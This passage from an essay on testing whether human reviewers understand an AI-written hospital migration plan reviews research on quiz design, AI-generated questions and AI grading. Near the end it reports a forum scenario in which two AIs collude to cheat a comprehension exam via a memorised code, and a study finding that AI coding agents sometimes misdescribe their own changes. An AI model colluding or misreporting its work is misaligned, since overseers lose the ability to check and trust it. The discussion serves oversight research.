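Dana reasoned well from the facts in the questions but didn't remember that the hospital deletes the old database on Monday. Dana also raised no objection before the questions started. Dana probably skimmed the plan and should read it again. Erik read the plan carefully and found a fault, but had trouble working out some of the consequences.

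This is a good reason to report results by question type, as long as nobody reads them as measures of separate abilities.

Even a report by question type can hide the most important mistake. Suppose Erik's wrong inference answer was on question 5. He thinks a dose missing from the new screen was never given, so a patient could get it twice. His three out of four on inference looks respectable, but his correct answers about the Monday deletion don't make that misunderstanding less dangerous.

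Leyton-Brown and Shoham require more than a good average for a similar reason. In their test, a person must also almost never give a "ridiculous" answer, meaning one that scores zero. This is much harder to establish than a good average. Ten random questions without a ridiculous answer are consistent with a true rate of up to 26%, and they suggest about 10,000 questions to check the very low rates they have in mind. The hospital can't ask a reviewer that many questions, but it doesn't need to sample at random, because it knows which four links matter most and can ask about each one directly.

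Failing a reviewer for a single wrong answer on a critical link would be too harsh. If a competent reviewer has a 95% chance of answering each of four critical questions correctly, they will get at least one wrong about 19% of the time. A better rule is to ask a second question about the same link and fail the reviewer only if that answer is also wrong. After a wrong answer to question 5, for example, the tester could ask where the record of a midnight dose is at 02:00 on Saturday. If the second question is no harder than the first, this rule reduces the risk of failing a competent reviewer to about 1%.

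The follow-up has to be an open question because, with four options each time, someone who knows nothing about the link has a 44% chance of guessing correctly at least once in two attempts.

If several reviewers get question 5 wrong, the hospital should also look at the plan. One more sentence in step 4, telling nurses to check the paper until staff have entered all of it, would protect patients better than a stricter test.

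### Leaving the plan open or taking it away

Recall questions such as 2 and 3 are of little use when reviewers can consult the plan. But taking the plan away penalises reviewers for forgetting an hour or a number that they would look up in ordinary work.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) compromised by leaving the code visible during the quiz but limiting the time. Twenty computer science students each read six short Java programs of roughly 30 to 70 lines, three of them with help from the chatbot Gemini. After each program, they had two to three minutes, depending on its length, to answer four multiple-choice questions without AI. The researchers set this limit to discourage students from rereading the code or putting off reading it until the quiz.

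The students averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, and they got all four questions right on about half of the programs. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to appear. Every quiz was timed and left the code visible, so we can't tell from the study whether the time limit worked or whether scores would have been lower with the code hidden.

A measure of mental workload did differ. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student had to press a button each time. Slower presses indicate a heavier workload. During the quiz, students were about 7% slower if they had read the program with AI, although they could no longer use it. White and colleagues suspect that these students had a weaker mental model of the code and had to work harder to answer. They concede that a higher workload can also be a sign of greater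 engagement, and the quiz scores don't show which explanation is right. Two reviewers with the same score on an open-plan test may likewise have done very different amounts of work to get it.

A time limit wouldn't help much with the hospital plan, because anyone can reread its six steps in less than a minute. It makes more sense for a 40-page plan, though it also penalises slow readers.

For the hospital, it's better to let the reviewer see the plan for only some of the questions. The plan should be open for question 1, which is part of the actual review. The tester takes it away for questions 2 to 7 to see what the reviewer remembered and understood from reading it. The reviewer gets it back for questions 8 to 10, because no line in the plan answers them and there is little point in testing whether somebody remembers "06:00" while they trace a failure. If a reviewer gets question 5 wrong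 without the plan but answers the follow-up correctly with it, they can work out the danger when asked, but they probably didn't see it when they first read the plan.

### Choosing an answer or explaining one

Multiple-choice answers are quick to mark, and two markers will always agree on the score. But the options change what some of the questions test. The options for question 1 would have to name the plan's faults, so the reviewer would no longer need to notice them. The options for question 4 would reveal the purpose of the copying back, even to a reviewer who had never thought of it.

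Open explanations avoid this problem but need a marking scheme that separates a correct explanation from one that merely sounds convincing. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, developed such a scheme for programmers who work with coding agents. Ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. After each task they explained their process and how their solution worked.

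The researchers scored the two explanations separately. A developer could get up to 3 points for a coherent account of the process, even if the solution was unfinished, and up to 4 for the explanation of the solution. Graders compared the second explanation with the code the developer had submitted, so a good description of how such features usually work was not enough.

One developer's code passed 112 of 136 automated tests, but the developer got none of the 14 available points for understanding and admitted, "I didn't really look at any files." Another developer's code passed only 31 tests, but that developer got 10 points. The other eight each ranked in the same half of the group for both performance and understanding. Ten people are too few to estimate how often the two diverge, but these results confirm that they can.

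Reviewers can give the same two kinds of explanation. "I went through every step, compared the times and looked for gaps" is a coherent account of a review, but contains nothing about how the plan works. A marker who is impressed by it could easily give credit for understanding. The solution scale adapts quite easily to the question "How does the plan protect the hospital if the new database fails?":

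| Points | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explanation of how it works | "There are good safeguards, and I checked them all." |
| 1 | Gets the central mechanism wrong | "Step 5 makes a spare copy for the archive." |
| 2 | Leaves out the central mechanism | "They keep the old database until Monday." |
| 3 | Correct but limited | "New entries go back to the old database, so the wards can return to it." |
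| 4 | Correct, specific and broad | "New entries go back to the old database until Monday at 06:00, so the wards can return to it without losing anything. After the deletion they can't. Friday night's doses are protected only once somebody has typed them in." |

The hospital should keep this score separate from any score for the reviewer's account of the review. Qiao and colleagues added the two kinds of score together for their main comparison, so a developer who described the process perfectly but couldn't explain the solution at all would still have got 6 of the 14 points.

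Marking explanations takes more judgment. In the same study, three AI models graded every answer, and the researchers revised the grading scales until the models agreed well (0.81 for solutions, where 1 is perfect agreement). They measured agreement on the same answers they had used to revise the scales, so it could be lower on new answers. A hospital with ten answers from one reviewer can have two people mark them independently and discuss any differences.

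A good explanation can also replace many questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove that if somebody explains the procedure behind an answer, a tester can give them credit for every other question that the procedure would answer. For example, a reviewer who says that the old database receives every new entry until Monday at 06:00 has also answered question 6 and the same question for any other hour of the weekend. The proof assumes that people reliably use the procedure they describe. The tester can check this with one question about an unexpected hour.

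Multiple choice makes more sense if hundreds of people have to take the same test. For a single reviewer, the time saved on marking isn't worth the hints the options give.

### Letting an AI write the questions

An AI can draft dozens of questions about a plan in seconds. The evidence suggests that the questions will be clear and have correct answers, but many will be too easy or of the wrong type.

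In *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation*, Tian, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written questions on 572 adults. The questions covered 20 textbook passages of roughly 400 words each, and people could look back at the passage without a time limit. Half of the questions came from GPT-5 after a single short instruction. The other half came from ReQUESTA, a system that also uses GPT-5 but plans, writes, checks and revises the questions in separate steps.

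| | Single instruction | ReQUESTA |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct answers | 90% | 79% |
| Gap between the best and worst quarters of readers | 17 points | 39 points |
| Expert rating of clarity (1 to 4) | 3.39 | 3.02 |
| Expert rating of how plausible the wrong options were (1 to 4) | 2.63 | 3.17 |

The experts found the intended answer correct for all 200 questions. The main problem with the single instruction was that weak readers did nearly as well as strong ones on its questions, perhaps partly because the wrong options were easier to rule out. The instruction was short and gave no advice on writing good options, so better instructions alone might have closed some of the gap. The study also had no group that answered without the passages, so it is unclear how many questions people could have answered from general knowledge.

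An AI asked for a particular kind of inference question may write a different kind. Ma, Flor and Wang (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, had GPT-4o write 357 questions, each meant to require a particular kind of inference. Human experts judged 93.8% of them to be good questions, but only 42.6% required the kind requested. This mismatch matters less for a hospital, because the researchers distinguished three kinds of inference, and a question of the wrong kind could still require another. Even so, the tester should check each question by writing down which steps are needed to answer it. If one step is enough, it's a recall question, even if the AI labelled it an inference question.

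Asking an AI to pick out the best questions doesn't solve the problem. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 42 language models predict how well 793 questions from Cambridge English reading tests separate stronger readers from weaker ones. Among questions at the same Cambridge difficulty level, the predictions typically had almost no correlation with the real results (0.01), and the best reached only 0.17. When the researchers instead had the models answer the questions and looked at which models got them right, the correlation rose to 0.23, still too low to replace a trial with people.

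AI judges may also favour AI-written questions. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), Google's Gemini rated about 1,000 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, at 4.80 out of 5 on average. Questions written by Gemini averaged 4.89 and those written by GPT averaged 4.82, with a similar number in each group. Gemini wasn't told where the questions came from, and the researchers suspect that the AI-written ones matched its style preferences. The differences are small, and the AI-written questions may simply have been good. But testing companies try out SAT questions on students, and a high rating from an AI doesn't replace that.

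The hospital can reasonably let an AI draft 40 questions, then choose ten and rewrite them itself. It should use a different AI from the one that wrote the plan, or at least not rely on the planner's answers. If the planner treated matching counts as proof of a good copy, its answer to question 7 will probably be "no", and a reviewer who answers correctly will lose a mark.

### Who knows the right answers?

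The tester could work out all ten answers for the hospital plan because the plan has only six steps. If an AI planned the move of 400 connected hospital systems in an order that no engineer could follow, a reviewer might need a comprehension test even more, but perhaps nobody could mark it.

*True understanding comes from passing exams*, a February 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to test people on things that only an AI has worked out. The AI explains its findings to a person, who then answers one yes-or-no question drawn at random from an enormous number of possible questions. The AI is rewarded if the answer is correct. It doesn't know which question will come up, and there are far too many to memorise, so its best strategy should be to help the person understand.

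The hospital plan shows why this could work on a small scale. The move lasts 56 hours and involves two databases, so with 10,000 records there are more than a million questions of the form "Does this database contain this record at this hour?" No one can memorise a million answers, but a reviewer with a good working model could answer nearly all of the questions using a few rules about when records move.

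For harder subjects, the person may not understand the questions, so the proposal adds a second AI that translates them into terms the person can follow. So that it can't slip the answer into its translation, the second AI knows only what both AIs knew before the first one received new evidence, and it has no access to the person. The second AI would consider each question close to 50–50, and the list includes the opposite of each question so that a person can't do well by always saying yes. To save time, the exam happens only occasionally, and without warning.

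One of several objections readers raised in the comments was that a random question will usually be about something unimportant. In the hospital example, most of the million questions would concern old records that nobody touches all weekend, and very few would concern Friday night's doses. A reviewer could do well on the exam and still miss the danger to patients. The post's author agreed that this was a problem. A tester can reduce it by drawing more questions about critical links, but then somebody has to know which links are critical.

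Another reader, commenting on a copy of the post on a second forum, suggested how the AIs could cheat. The first AI could have the person memorise a meaningless code as a row of imagined objects. The second could then translate a technical question into one like "Is the third object a warm colour?", which the person would answer correctly without understanding anything. The author replied that this would be brittle, since both AIs would need to know the exact sequence, but conceded that nobody knew whether memorised data could beat understanding when there are a billion possible questions. A third objection was that there may be few subjects in which a machine can generate huge numbers of questions that people can understand only after translation.

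Under the proposal, people also still have to trust the AI's answers. Only the first AI has them, and it derives them from its own model of the world, so a person would pass just as easily if that model were wrong.

A tester who doesn't want to depend on the planner has three other sources for an answer key:

| Source of the key | Available before approval? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal or simulation | Yes | Leaves out whatever its builders didn't think of |
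| Observed outcome | Only if a small part of the plan goes first | Gives no answers about failures that didn't happen |
| Independent experts | Yes | They may disagree, or be unable to follow the plan |

A rehearsal on copies of the databases is the best source for questions about what will happen, because it can supply answers that nobody could have predicted. But a rehearsal without nurses won't show that somebody might misread the screen at 06:15, and it can't show why a step is in the plan.

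Observed outcomes seem like the most trustworthy source because they come from the real move, but they arrive too late to inform the approval, and the outcomes of a single weekend cover very few what-if questions. If the copying back worked, for example, nobody learns what would have happened if it had failed.

Observations can also mislead. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest about how to get AI systems to reveal what they know, uses the example of a camera that watches a diamond. If somebody steals the diamond and hacks the camera, the picture looks the same as if the diamond were safe. The hospital's record counts can mislead in a similar way. A key based on them alone would mark "the copy is correct" as right even if some doses were wrong.

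Experts can answer questions about purposes and missing steps, which a simulation can't. They should work separately and without the AI's explanation of the plan, because otherwise their agreement may only show that they all found the explanation convincing. The explanation could also be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI agents' descriptions of their code changes sometimes list changes the agent never made, or understate how much it changed. Only 1.7% of the descriptions were badly inconsistent with the code, so they are usually a reasonable starting point, but not a safe answer key for a critical link.

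The hospital can combine these sources by using a rehearsal to answer questions 6, 8 and 9, and asking two experts about questions 1, 4 and 5. If the experts can't agree on what a nurse should conclude at 06:15, the hospital should settle that in the plan before testing anybody.

There may be critical questions about the 400 connected systems that neither a rehearsal nor an expert can answer. If so, a high score would show only that the reviewer agrees with the AI. The hospital could ask for a plan that moves one ward first and keeps that ward's old database for a month. People could understand a plan of that size, and moving the first ward would answer some of these questions before the other wards move.
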